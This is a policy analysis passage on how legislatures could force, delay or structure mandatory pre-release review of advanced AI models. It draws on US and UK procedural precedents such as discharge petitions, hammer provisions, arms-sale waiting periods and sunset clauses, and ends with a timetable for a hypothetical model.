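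A letter doesn't oblige a leader to do anything. Hawley and Blumenthal could have offered their bill as an amendment to one already on the floor, but the majority leader speaks first and can fill all the available places with his own amendments. It is hard to know whether they had 60 votes. Bipartisan votes do sometimes go well past that number. On November 9, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

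### The House discharge petition

Ordinary members of the House of Representatives can bring up a bill without their leaders' consent. Once a bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days (days on which the House sits), a member can file a petition to take it away from the committee. If 218 members (a majority of the full House) sign, the petition waits another seven legislative days. Any signer can then announce a motion to bring up the bill, and the Speaker has to schedule it within two legislative days.

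In 2025, members of the House signed a petition to force a vote on a bill to release the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By late September it had 217 signatures, and Adelita Grijalva, who had just won a special election in Arizona, had promised to add the last one needed. Speaker Johnson, who opposed the petition, kept the House away from Washington during a government shutdown and did not swear Grijalva in until November 12, seven weeks after her election. She signed that day. Six days later the House passed the bill 427 to 1, the Senate agreed by unanimous consent, and President Trump signed it.

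Only four Republicans had signed the petition, but nearly all House Republicans voted for the bill once they had to vote in public. A public vote might help a bill on AI review in the same way, because many members would rather not oppose safety testing on the record. The seven weeks show that the Speaker can delay a petition by sending members home, because the waiting period counts only legislative days. A petition also can't force the Senate to act. In January 2026 another petition got the House to pass a three-year extension of health-insurance subsidies, but a similar bill had fallen short of 60 votes in the Senate four weeks earlier.

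Supporters also have to start early. The American AI Security Act dates from November 10 and will expire when this Congress ends on January 3. The House would have to sit on 30 days in under eight weeks, including Thanksgiving and Christmas, before anyone could file a petition.

### Expedited procedures written into a statute

Congress can also commit in advance to holding a vote. Under the Trade Act of 1974, once the president submitted a bill to carry out a trade agreement, committees had a fixed number of days to report it. If they missed the deadline, the bill left committee automatically. Each chamber then had to vote by a deadline, with limited debate and no amendments. Limiting debate removes the need for cloture in the Senate, so a simple majority is enough to pass the bill.

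Such a procedure would suit the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because Congress would have to approve any new definition the Secretary of Energy proposed. Without deadlines, an outdated definition could last for years. Committees might have 20 days to report the proposal, and each chamber another 10 days to vote on it.

But the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a majority can switch the procedure off. House Democrats did this in April 2008, when they suspended the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia that President Bush had submitted. Congress didn't approve the agreement until 2011. In March 2025 House Republicans wanted to avoid voting on the emergency behind President Trump's tariffs. A 1976 law guaranteed a vote within 18 calendar days, so they passed a rule that no day for the rest of the year would count toward that limit. An expedited procedure keeps a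 committee chair or a few stubborn senators from blocking a vote, but it fails when the majority wants to avoid one.

### Attachment to a bill that must pass

Lawmakers often attach proposals to bills that are too important to fail. They usually choose the defence authorisation bill, which has passed every year for half a century. A member can add a proposal in committee, on the floor or in the private negotiations where leaders reconcile the House and Senate versions. Both chambers then vote on the whole package, and the president can only accept or reject all of it.

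Three bills restricting exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment took this route in 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, House and Senate leaders had approved attaching the bills and needed only the consent of Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin also got a bill on online child exploitation into a package of amendments to the Senate's version. None of these measures would require anyone to review a model before release.

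In practice, a measure needs the agreement of a handful of leaders and committee chairs, most of whom can remove it without a public vote. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a chip-export measure stripped from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, told Nvidia's chief executive at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against him. Measures that survive can also be weakened. One of the 2026 bills originally banned companies from servicing restricted chip-making machines in China, but it now only requires them to get American permission.

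A drafter who wants to attach a review requirement should therefore list the provisions it can't work without. The requirement still works if negotiators shorten the window from 30 business days to 20, but it does very little if they delete the developer's duty to wait.

### What the November elections changed

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Bills from the old Congress have to start again, but their supporters will control the committees and the Senate floor.

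Democrats will still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. A veto by President Trump would be a bigger obstacle, because overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans.

Vetoing a must-pass bill is politically risky. When Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him, with 81 votes to 13 in the Senate. But the defence bill after this one probably won't pass until the end of 2027, and by then developers will have released several more generations of models. A spending bill could come sooner, though its negotiators would be rushing to avoid a shutdown and might drop anything controversial.

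Democrats also have to agree among themselves. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain, and lawmakers have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, Senator Chris Van Hollen would leave near-term bills with the existing committees and have the Senate take them up faster if they have broad support there. That would ease the shortage of floor time, but a single objector could still force the Senate to go through cloture.

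Nat Purser, who works on policy for a group that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential", partly because state laws are putting pressure on Congress. She may be right. The most likely deal would trade some override of state laws, which Cruz and the White House want, for a federal review that Democrats want. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, so it may offer Republicans too little.

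### Deadlines for an agency

Even a successful vote may only shift the delay from Congress to an agency. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to write the regulations for the bill's reviews, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Until those regulations exist, a developer may not know whether its model is covered or what to hand over.

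The usual remedy is a deadline in the statute. If the agency misses it, someone harmed by the delay can ask a federal court to order the agency to act. Usually the judge then sets a new deadline, or the two sides negotiate one. The judge rarely writes the rule or imposes a fine.

Agencies often miss such deadlines. A 1985 study by the Environmental Law Institute and the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found that the EPA had met about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it. Three years after the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, the law firm Davis Polk found that regulators had missed roughly three-fifths of the rulemaking deadlines that had passed.

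Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) examined about two decades of entries from agencies across the federal government in the Unified Agenda, the twice-yearly list in which agencies report the rules they are working on and any deadlines that apply. Deadlines seemed to speed agencies up, but only modestly. Agencies working to a deadline were also more likely to issue rules without first asking the public to comment.

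The Unified Agenda doesn't measure the quality of rules, so skipped comment periods are only indirect evidence of lower quality. Congress may also set deadlines mainly for urgent rules, where an agency would have had good reason to skip a step anyway. But the finding fits the FDA's experience with drug approvals, and it matters for AI because developers and outside testers know things about these models that the Commerce Department doesn't. A forcing clause should protect time for comment as well as set a deadline.

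### The hazardous-waste hammer of 1984

A hammer provision attaches an automatic consequence to a missed deadline. Congress used one in 1984, when it amended the main law on hazardous waste, because many members did not trust the EPA to act on its own. The agency's head had resigned the year before in a dispute over toxic-waste clean-ups.

The amendments required the EPA to decide how thoroughly companies had to treat each kind of hazardous waste before putting it in the ground. Rules for certain solvents and dioxins were due by November 1986, and rules for a second group, including some wastes with cyanides and toxic metals, by July 1987. The EPA had to rank the remaining listed wastes and set rules for the first third by August 1988, the second by June 1989 and the last by May 1990.

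For the first two groups, Congress banned land disposal if the EPA missed its deadline for setting standards. For the first two-thirds of the remaining wastes, a missed deadline triggered a milder restriction called the "soft hammer". Companies could still put these wastes in landfills, but only if the landfill met stricter design requirements and the company certified that no practical treatment was available. From May 8, 1990, companies could not put any listed waste in the ground unless the EPA had set a standard for it.

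The EPA issued its rules on time for the solvents and for the second group. It left some wastes in the next two groups to the soft hammer, then finished the last group on the final day, May 8, 1990. This was a large improvement for an agency that had met about one deadline in seven.

The hammer probably worked because it threatened the regulated companies. Companies usually gain when a regulator is slow, but here a missed deadline would have left them with waste and nowhere to put it, so they had a strong reason to help the EPA finish on time.

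The EPA's speed had drawbacks. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of the last rule because they let companies dilute certain wastes without dealing with all the toxic ingredients. The EPA had also used a provision meant for shortages of treatment capacity to give companies three more months to comply with that rule. And staff working to finish a rule before a hammer takes effect can't spend that time on duties without one.

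Congress used a gentler version for food labels. Under a 1990 law, if the FDA didn't finish its new labelling rules by November 8, 1992, its proposed rules would become final. Two government departments were still arguing about the rules when the date passed. President Bush settled the dispute within four weeks, and the FDA published its final rules in January. A default like this is less frightening than a ban but more believable, because the agency wrote it and companies are known to be able to comply with it.

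A penalty meant to force a decision can also take effect because the people who were supposed to prevent it fail to agree. In 2011 Congress gave a committee of its own members until late November to agree on cutting the deficit, with automatic spending cuts to follow if they didn't. Both parties disliked those cuts, but each disliked the other's proposals more. The committee failed, and the cuts began in 2013.

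### A letter that the prime minister had to send

The British Parliament went further in September 2019 and told the prime minister, Boris Johnson, what to write. The United Kingdom was due to leave the European Union on October 31. Johnson had promised to leave on that date with or without an agreement, but most members of the House of Commons wanted to rule out leaving without one.

The government normally controls the Commons timetable. On September 3, members voted by 328 to 301 to take it over for a day, and on September 4 they passed a bill through all its Commons stages. It became law on September 9 as the European Union (Withdrawal) (No. 2) Act 2019. Johnson suspended Parliament that night for a planned five weeks, so his opponents had little time to spare.

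The Act gave the prime minister until October 19 to get the Commons to approve either a withdrawal agreement or leaving without one. If he got neither, he had until the end of that day to ask the European Council for an extension. A schedule to the Act contained the full text of the letter he had to send to the Council's president. It stated that "the United Kingdom is seeking a further extension" and proposed 11 p.m. on January 31, 2020, as the new exit date, or earlier if both sides had ratified an agreement. If the Council agreed to that date, he had to accept immediately. If it offered another, he had to accept it within two days unless the Commons voted against it.

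On October 19 the Commons put off approving the agreement Johnson had just negotiated. He sent the letter that night without signing it, along with a second, signed letter arguing that an extension would be a mistake. The Council treated the unsigned letter as a valid request and granted the extension on October 28.

Johnson's two letters show how little a reluctant official can do to resist when a statute specifies the date, the act and the wording. If the Act had told him to make "all reasonable efforts" to get an extension, he could have made feeble efforts and argued in court until October 31 about whether they were enough. The request also worked whether or not he meant it. Reviewing an AI model is different because a reviewer who doesn't want to find anything can run the tests badly. Parliament's method therefore suits formal acts such as publishing a rule, sending a notice or starting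 a statutory time limit.

This approach works only if a majority holds together long enough to take control of the timetable and pass the law. Even then, an American president could veto the bill, though the British government could not.

### A forcing clause for AI review rules

A forcing clause for AI could combine the hammer with the 2019 Act's precision. The draft below uses the numbers from the review proposed earlier, and lawyers would need to tighten its wording.

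1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce shall publish final rules for pre-deployment review. The rules shall fix the trigger, the contents of a complete submission, the review window and the expiry rule.
2. A rule satisfies this section only if the public had at least 45 days to comment on the proposal, and if it bars release until the reviewer has had at least 20 business days with the version that the developer will release.
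3. On day 181, and on any later day when no rule that satisfies this section is in force, the default in paragraph 4 applies without action by any official.
4. No developer may release a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train until a reviewer has examined that version for 30 business days. If the government does not accept the model within three business days, the developer shall hire an independent evaluator.
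5. No official may waive or suspend the default. A state attorney general, or a competitor that has delayed its own release to comply, may ask a federal court to stop a release that breaches the default or the rules.

Suppose the Secretary opposes mandatory review and at first does nothing. On day 181 the default applies, with a window ten business days longer than the Secretary's own rules would need. In the earlier example, waiting cost a developer $4.2 million per working day, so the extra ten days would cost $42 million per model. Developers would have a reason to press the Secretary to finish the rules, as the waste companies did with the EPA. The gap shouldn't be much larger than ten days, because an official who wanted the strictest possible review could then miss the deadline on purpose.

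The Secretary might instead publish an empty rule, with a window "of appropriate length". That wouldn't satisfy paragraph 2, so the default would still apply. A court would have to decide whether a rule qualifies, and the clause should give it a deadline of perhaps 30 days. The decision can't go to an official who answers to Congress. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of an automatic budget-cutting law because it gave executive power to the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove.

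A third tactic is to publish a good rule and repeal it a year later, which is why paragraph 3 applies on "any later day". A fourth is to leave the government reviewer without staff. Under paragraph 4, developers would then go to private evaluators, so the review would still happen but would be weaker without classified intelligence.

The Secretary could also rush the rule. A proposal published on day 134 would leave 45 days for comments and one day to read them. Courts have thrown out rules because an agency ignored serious comments, and if that happened here, the default would return. Requiring the proposal by day 90 would be safer because the Secretary would have about six weeks to consider the comments.

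Refusing to enforce the law is the hardest tactic to stop. In 2024 Congress banned TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese parent company sold it by January 19, 2025. The deadline passed without a sale and the ban took effect as written, but only the attorney general could enforce it. President Trump told the Justice Department not to, first for 75 days and then through repeated extensions, until a deal closed a year later.

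Paragraph 5 exists for that reason. A competitor that waited can point to lost sales, so a federal court is more likely to hear its case than an ordinary citizen's. But it may not want to sue if it hopes to release its own next model early. State attorneys general have less to lose, but some courts may doubt that a state has suffered harm that entitles it to sue.

If the default lasts, its fixed compute threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, so a Secretary who wanted a weaker law could gradually get one by never writing a rule. Halving the threshold every year would slow this down, but it would eventually cover some harmless models. Congress could also undo the whole clause by moving day 181 in one line of the next defence bill.

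## Use legislative procedure to defer a decision

Congress could defer the review rules by moving day 181 in the forcing clause above to a later day. Lawmakers can defer a bill, which leaves the law as it is, or an agency's rule, so that nobody has to obey it yet. They can also defer an act, such as selling a missile or releasing a model, until someone has had time to examine it. Deferring the bill or the rule helps a developer that dislikes review, while deferring the release gives a reviewer more time.

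### Postponing a bill

When the US Senate postpones a bill to a set day, the bill comes back automatically on that day. Most other motions that sound like they delay a bill in effect reject it. Postponing a bill indefinitely kills it, and so does tabling it (in Britain, tabling a bill means putting it forward). Senators can't debate a motion to table and can pass it by a simple majority, so it is a quick way to dispose of a proposal without voting on its merits.

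Sending a bill back to committee can delay it or kill it. If the motion requires the committee to report within three days, the bill should return soon. If the motion sets no date, the committee can keep the bill until the Congress ends. The objection that stopped Senator Warner's bill in September 2026 didn't set a date either.

Deferring a decision to a set date can amount to rejecting it. Members of the British House of Commons can move to read a bill "upon this day six months". If the motion passes, the bill is defeated, and nobody expects it to return six months later.

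The House of Lords, the unelected chamber, can delay a bill. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, if the Lords reject a bill, the Commons can pass it again in the next session and make it law without their consent. At least a year must pass between the first main Commons debate on the bill and the Commons passing it for the second time. The Hunting Act 2004 became law this way, nearly two years after that first debate. The Lords can delay a bill on tax or spending for only a month.

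This delay ends only if the Commons still wants the bill a year later. A government in its last year before an election may not get a second chance to pass the bill, so the Lords' delay could effectively block it. A bill to require AI review would be safer if introduced early in a parliament.

### How Congress can delay an arms sale

A report-and-wait provision requires someone to report a planned act to the legislature and then wait for a set period. The best-known American example covers weapons sales to foreign countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) describes the procedure, which runs as follows:

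1. The State Department informally tells the two foreign-affairs committees about a major sale, usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. A member with serious concerns can place a "hold". The department generally respects holds, but it doesn't have to.
2. The president formally notifies Congress. For most countries this applies to major equipment worth at least $14 million, or other defence goods and services worth at least $50 million.
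3. The government waits 30 calendar days, or 15 for NATO members and five other allies. A recess doesn't stop the clock.
4. Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval. If the Senate committee doesn't report one within ten days, supporters can move to take it to the floor, where debate is limited to ten hours. The House has no similar way around its committee.
5. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

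As of August 2024, Congress had never blocked a sale with such a resolution, although the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* counts 274 resolutions of disapproval that members have introduced since 1974.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986. On April 8, President Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia Stinger, Sidewinder and Harpoon missiles. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 on May 6, and the House by 356 to 62 a day later. Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the Stingers, the shoulder-fired missiles that worried Congress most. On June 5 the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

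So the waiting period changed what Saudi Arabia got. Congress has also influenced the timing and contents of other sales, and may have deterred presidents from proposing some. But these effects depend on the president expecting opposition in Congress, and he can avoid the wait by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration did this for 22 sales to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both chambers voted to stop some of them, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

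The law also covers weapons that change after Congress has been notified of the sale, a problem AI reviewers will recognise. If an upgrade makes a weapon more capable or sensitive than Congress was told, the government must report the change at least 45 days before delivery. A big enough upgrade needs a new notice, as if it were a separate sale.

### Why the Supreme Court left waiting periods alone

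Congress used to have a much stronger tool, the legislative veto. Hundreds of laws let one or both chambers, or sometimes a single committee, cancel an official decision without the president's agreement.

An immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, because of the hardship it would cause. The law let either chamber of Congress overturn such a suspension, and the House did so for Chadha and five others. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional. The House had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, which requires a law passed by both chambers and presented to the president. Two weeks later the Court also rejected a veto that needed both chambers but not the president.

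A waiting period is valid under this reasoning because it is part of a law that went through the full legislative process. Once an official sends the notice, the period runs without another vote, so no part of Congress changes anyone's rights afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) notes that the Court cited such provisions approvingly.

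The decision greatly reduced Congress's power. Under the arms-sales law before *Chadha*, the two votes in May 1986 would have stopped the whole Saudi sale. After the decision, opponents needed two-thirds of each chamber.

The law is less clear when Congress can lengthen the wait. One statute sets a 30-day period but extends it automatically if both chambers pass a disapproval, to give the president time to decide and Congress time to override a veto. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such an extension. Lower courts have allowed an automatic pause in government contracts while the Comptroller General, who answers to Congress, examines a losing bidder's complaint. An outsider starts that pause, which has a time limit, and officials can override it in urgent cases. But a federal appeals court rejected an arrangement that let a board made up mostly of members of Congress choose to delay decisions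 by Washington's airport authority.

A drafter should therefore have the review period start when the developer or agency gives notice, and shouldn't let a committee extend it. A reviewer in the executive branch can extend it, because doing so is carrying out the law.

Congress wrote nearly 1,000 more legislative vetoes in the thirty years after *Chadha* held them unconstitutional. Agencies sometimes obey them because the committees that hold the vetoes also control their budgets. An AI developer doesn't get its budget from Congress, so an unenforceable veto would probably restrain it much less.

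### Repeated votes in Britain

The UK Parliament doesn't have this constitutional problem. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a minister must lay a treaty before Parliament and normally can't ratify it until 21 days on which both Houses sit have passed. If the Commons votes against ratification, the minister can give reasons for going ahead, which starts another 21 such days. The Commons can then vote again, with no limit on the number of votes.

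A majority can therefore block a treaty indefinitely, but it has to keep renewing its objection, and the government has to keep answering. That seems fairer than a single vote that ends the matter or a delay that nobody has to defend. But the Act doesn't guarantee a debate, and the government usually controls what the Commons discusses. Ministers can also bypass the waiting period in exceptional cases.

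The Lords have less power here. In January 2024 they voted by 214 to 171 that the government should not ratify its asylum treaty with Rwanda until the promised safeguards were in place. The minister only had to explain why he disagreed, and the government ratified the treaty that April.

Parliament delays most detailed rules in one of two ways. Under the negative procedure, a rule stands unless either House votes it down within 40 days, not counting long recesses, and ministers usually leave at least 21 days before it takes effect. The Commons last voted one down in 1979. Under the affirmative procedure, a rule normally can't take effect until both Houses approve it. The two procedures differ in whether inaction counts as approval or refusal, as do the expiry rules for AI reviews. For urgent matters, some laws let a rule take effect at once but cancel it if Parliament doesn't approve it within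 a few weeks.

A vote to delay can defeat a rule as well as a bill. In October 2015 the House of Lords voted to delay approving cuts to tax credits until the government produced a plan to protect existing claimants for three years. The government abandoned the cuts the next month.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 also makes American agencies wait, normally 60 days, before a major rule can take effect, while Congress decides whether to pass a joint resolution against it. If that resolution becomes law, the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation, so one resolution could block AI review rules for years.

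This also creates a problem for the forcing clause proposed earlier. If the Secretary published good rules on day 180, they might not take effect until day 240, and the stricter default would apply for two months even though the Secretary had met the deadline. The clause should require publication by day 120 and move up the deadlines for the proposal and comments too.

### A waiting period for a model's release

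Congress couldn't usefully examine every new model. With 30 models a year, as in the earlier staffing example, a notice would arrive every 12 days, and members would soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to notify Congress only when a release would go ahead despite a serious finding that nobody has fixed, or when an official has waived part of the review. A clause might read:

1. If the reviewer reports a serious finding, or an official waives any part of a review, the Secretary of Commerce shall notify the responsible committees of both chambers within one day.
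2. The developer may not release the model for 15 calendar days after that notice, unless the reviewer first confirms a repair.
3. If fewer than three voting days fall within those 15 days, the wait continues until each chamber has had three, but never beyond day 45.
4. The Secretary shall publish the model's name, the date of the notice and the general reason for it. Technical details go to the committees in a classified annex.
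5. In an emergency, the president may allow named users to have the model early, with written reasons.

The first test is a recess, such as the six weeks the House planned to be away before the 2026 election. If the Secretary had sent the notice on the first day of that recess, an ordinary 15-day wait would have ended almost four weeks before members returned. Paragraph 3 would keep the model back until about day 45. It counts voting days because Congress often holds sessions of a few minutes during a recess, with hardly anyone present. Counting voting days without a limit would be worse, because a Congress that went home for the summer could unintentionally hold up a model for months.

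Secrecy is a harder problem, because even a notice without technical details would tell attackers which unreleased model is worth stealing. The arms sales process partly addresses this with a confidential notice before the public one. An AI clause could delay the public notice for a few days while the developer tightened its security, but it shouldn't remove the notice, because the president has much less reason to expect political trouble if only a few committee members know about a dangerous finding and can't discuss it.

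Congress would also rarely pass a law in time. In 1986 both chambers took 29 days after the notice to vote against the Saudi sale, and the attempt to override the veto failed on day 58. A 15-day wait gives members time to question officials, who might then ask the developer for a repair, but it can't reliably stop a release. A 60-day wait might, but it would cost the developer $180 million in the first section's example.

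If the reviewer reports its finding halfway through a 20-business-day review, Congress's 15 days will end at about the same time as the review and add almost no delay. This short wait seems better for most models, and the power to hold a release for longer should stay with the agency and the courts.

The emergency exception needs narrow limits because presidents have used the similar exception for arms sales broadly. Under paragraph 5, the president could give a dangerous but useful model to hospitals under attack, but couldn't use an emergency declaration to let the developer sell it to everyone.

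### Pausing development until a condition is met

A moratorium defers a whole activity, so nobody has to decide case by case. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of the most advanced systems. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, the pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before each release. Individuals who violated the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters.

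The sponsors argue that they are only holding companies to their earlier promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. That isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

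A moratorium also solves the problem of the rival on day 10, at least within the United States, because the rival has to stop too. Some heads of AI companies have expressed support for something like this. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

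The strongest argument against the bill is that American law can't make Chinese developers stop. Its sponsors want the government to negotiate an international ban, but the domestic pause would take effect without one. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, the most capable models could soon come from companies that no American reviewer can inspect. President Trump objects on broader grounds. He told the United Nations that he wouldn't "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, answered the industry's version of the argument about competition by saying that the race is "the product of choices".

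A pause would also leave today's models in use, with whatever flaws they have, and might stop work on safer ones. The bill's scope is uncertain too. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say current models already do. Casar has promised that nobody will take away people's ChatGPT, but a court would go by the bill's text.

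The condition for ending the pause is a problem even for someone who wants a pause, because "fully staffed" could mean almost anything. A president who disliked the pause could hire 50 people, publish two pages of rules and declare the department ready. A Senate that liked it could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. Senate Republicans did something similar to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010. Some of the bureau's powers depended on having a director, and the Senate didn't confirm one until July 2013 because Republicans wanted to change the bureau's structure first.

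Even officials who want to end a pause can take a long time to do it. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, until it had a policy for reviewing them. It lifted the pause in December 2017, more than three years later. For comparison, AI developers went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra in about three and a half years.

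Another of Sanders' bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), has a different kind of condition. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Officials couldn't end that moratorium with empty rules, but 41 senators could keep it going indefinitely by blocking the law. Data centre builders would have a strong reason to lobby for safeguards, as companies do under a hammer provision.

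A condition that outsiders can check would be better, such as final rules on a fixed list of subjects and 100 technical reviewers on the payroll. An inspector general would confirm both. The pause should also have an end date, perhaps 18 months away. If the department still isn't ready then, developers could resume under a default review by independent evaluators, so officials couldn't get either a permanent ban or an unreviewed release by doing nothing.

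### When a delay postpones oversight

The European Union postponed some of its AI rules just before they were due to apply. Under the AI Act, duties for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law came into force on July 27. It moved those duties to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review.

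The EU had a decent reason for the delay, because companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards that the standards bodies hadn't finished writing. The European Commission first proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. The final law fixed the dates instead, so late standards can't affect when the duties start, but companies may again have to comply without them.

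The delay will have effects beyond 2027, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies now have sixteen more months to sell systems that may never have to comply. A drafter who postpones a review duty should make it apply to products released in the meantime, perhaps with a few extra months to comply. The EU did not postpone the separate duties for general-purpose models, which cover the most capable systems.

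In the United States, the main proposed delay would apply to the states. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would stop states from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the limit. The Senate had already rejected a longer limit in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze from a budget bill (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

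The draft leaves states free to regulate how people use AI, but it defines "development" to include testing a model before deployment and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A state law requiring pre-deployment review would therefore almost certainly be barred, and the draft wouldn't replace it with a federal review. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have to undergo outside audits every six months and publish their risk assessments before a release, but no outsider would have to examine the new model first.

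Supporters of preempting state AI laws want to avoid what Representative Erin Houchin called "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). That concern is reasonable for reviews, since a developer can't sensibly give each of 50 states 30 days with a model. Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has stalled. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". Preemption would be much easier to defend if it began only when a federal review was running, so that states kept their powers for as long as Congress or the Commerce Department delayed.

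The FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's safety provisions in July, would limit states more narrowly. It would stop them from adding duties on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary doesn't mention an end date for this limit.

### When a sunset clause helps

The June draft also has a sunset clause, which would end the independent audits after three years unless the legislature renews them. Whether a sunset clause protects a review regime depends mostly on who would suffer if the regime lapsed.

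The fees that drug companies pay the FDA expire every five years, and Congress has renewed them every time since 1992. Without the money, the FDA would lose reviewers and companies would wait longer for decisions on their applications, so the industry wants renewal as much as the agency does. Congress can also adjust the deadlines at each renewal.

A programme that inspected high-risk chemical plants to keep terrorists from getting dangerous chemicals had fewer powerful supporters. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension by unanimous consent. The programme lapsed on July 28, and inspectors lost their legal authority to enter the plants.

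AI review looks more like the chemical inspections. Developers would save time and money if it lapsed, and their supporters in Congress could let that happen by doing nothing. A drafter can give developers a reason to seek renewal by tying the review to something they want. The June draft nearly does this, because its audits and its limit on state laws would end on the same day. If Congress did nothing, developers would lose their protection from state laws. But each provision has its own sunset clause, so Congress could renew the limit on state laws and let the audits end. A single clause covering both would make that harder, though a later Congress could still separate them.

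A sunset clause can also help a review law pass, since a sceptical senator may accept for three years what he would not accept permanently. The clause is useful when the law relies on a number that will go out of date, such as a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the law should require an independent assessment a year before the end date and guarantee a vote on renewal in both chambers. Otherwise Congress may let the law lapse without considering whether it worked.

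If a review takes 30 days and the law expires in 20, a developer with a finished model can release it sooner by waiting for the law to expire than by submitting it. Reviews would effectively stop a month early. The duty to submit models for review should continue for any model whose main training run began before the law's end date, and the reviewer should keep enough money to finish those reviews.

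## Write the timetable and check that it was kept

A review rule that looks strict can fail because nobody worked out which day counts as day one. A drafter can find such gaps by writing out the dates for a single model and then checking how they would change if something went wrong.

### A timetable for one model

Suppose that a developer plans to release a model called Heron on Tuesday, May 18, 2027. Heron is invented, and its timetable rests on these assumptions:

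- Heron needs a full review, and only the developer and the reviewer may use it until the reviewer has decided.
- The review window opens at least 45 days after the developer gives notice, so that the reviewer can prepare.
- The reviewer has three business days to certify the submission and 20 to test the model, as proposed earlier.
- The reviewer sends interim findings on day 10, and the developer has five business days to reply.
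- Checking a repair takes five business days. The developer leaves room for one repair and launches on the Tuesday after that.
- Business days follow the US federal calendar, so Memorial Day (May 31) doesn't count.

Some of the records in the table are hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Step | Date in 2027 | Who acts | Record left behind | If it is late |
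|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Wednesday, February 17 (90 days before release) | Developer | Register entry with a code name and the expected dates | The window may open later |
| Submission | Tuesday, April 6 | Developer | Time-stamped list of files, with a hash of each | The later dates move back too |
| Certified start | Friday, April 9, for a window opening Monday, April 12 | Reviewer | Signed certificate, or a list of what is missing | The window opens anyway |
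| Interim findings | Friday, April 23 (day 10) | Reviewer | Dated memo to the developer | The reviewer can't use anything it already knew to justify an extension |
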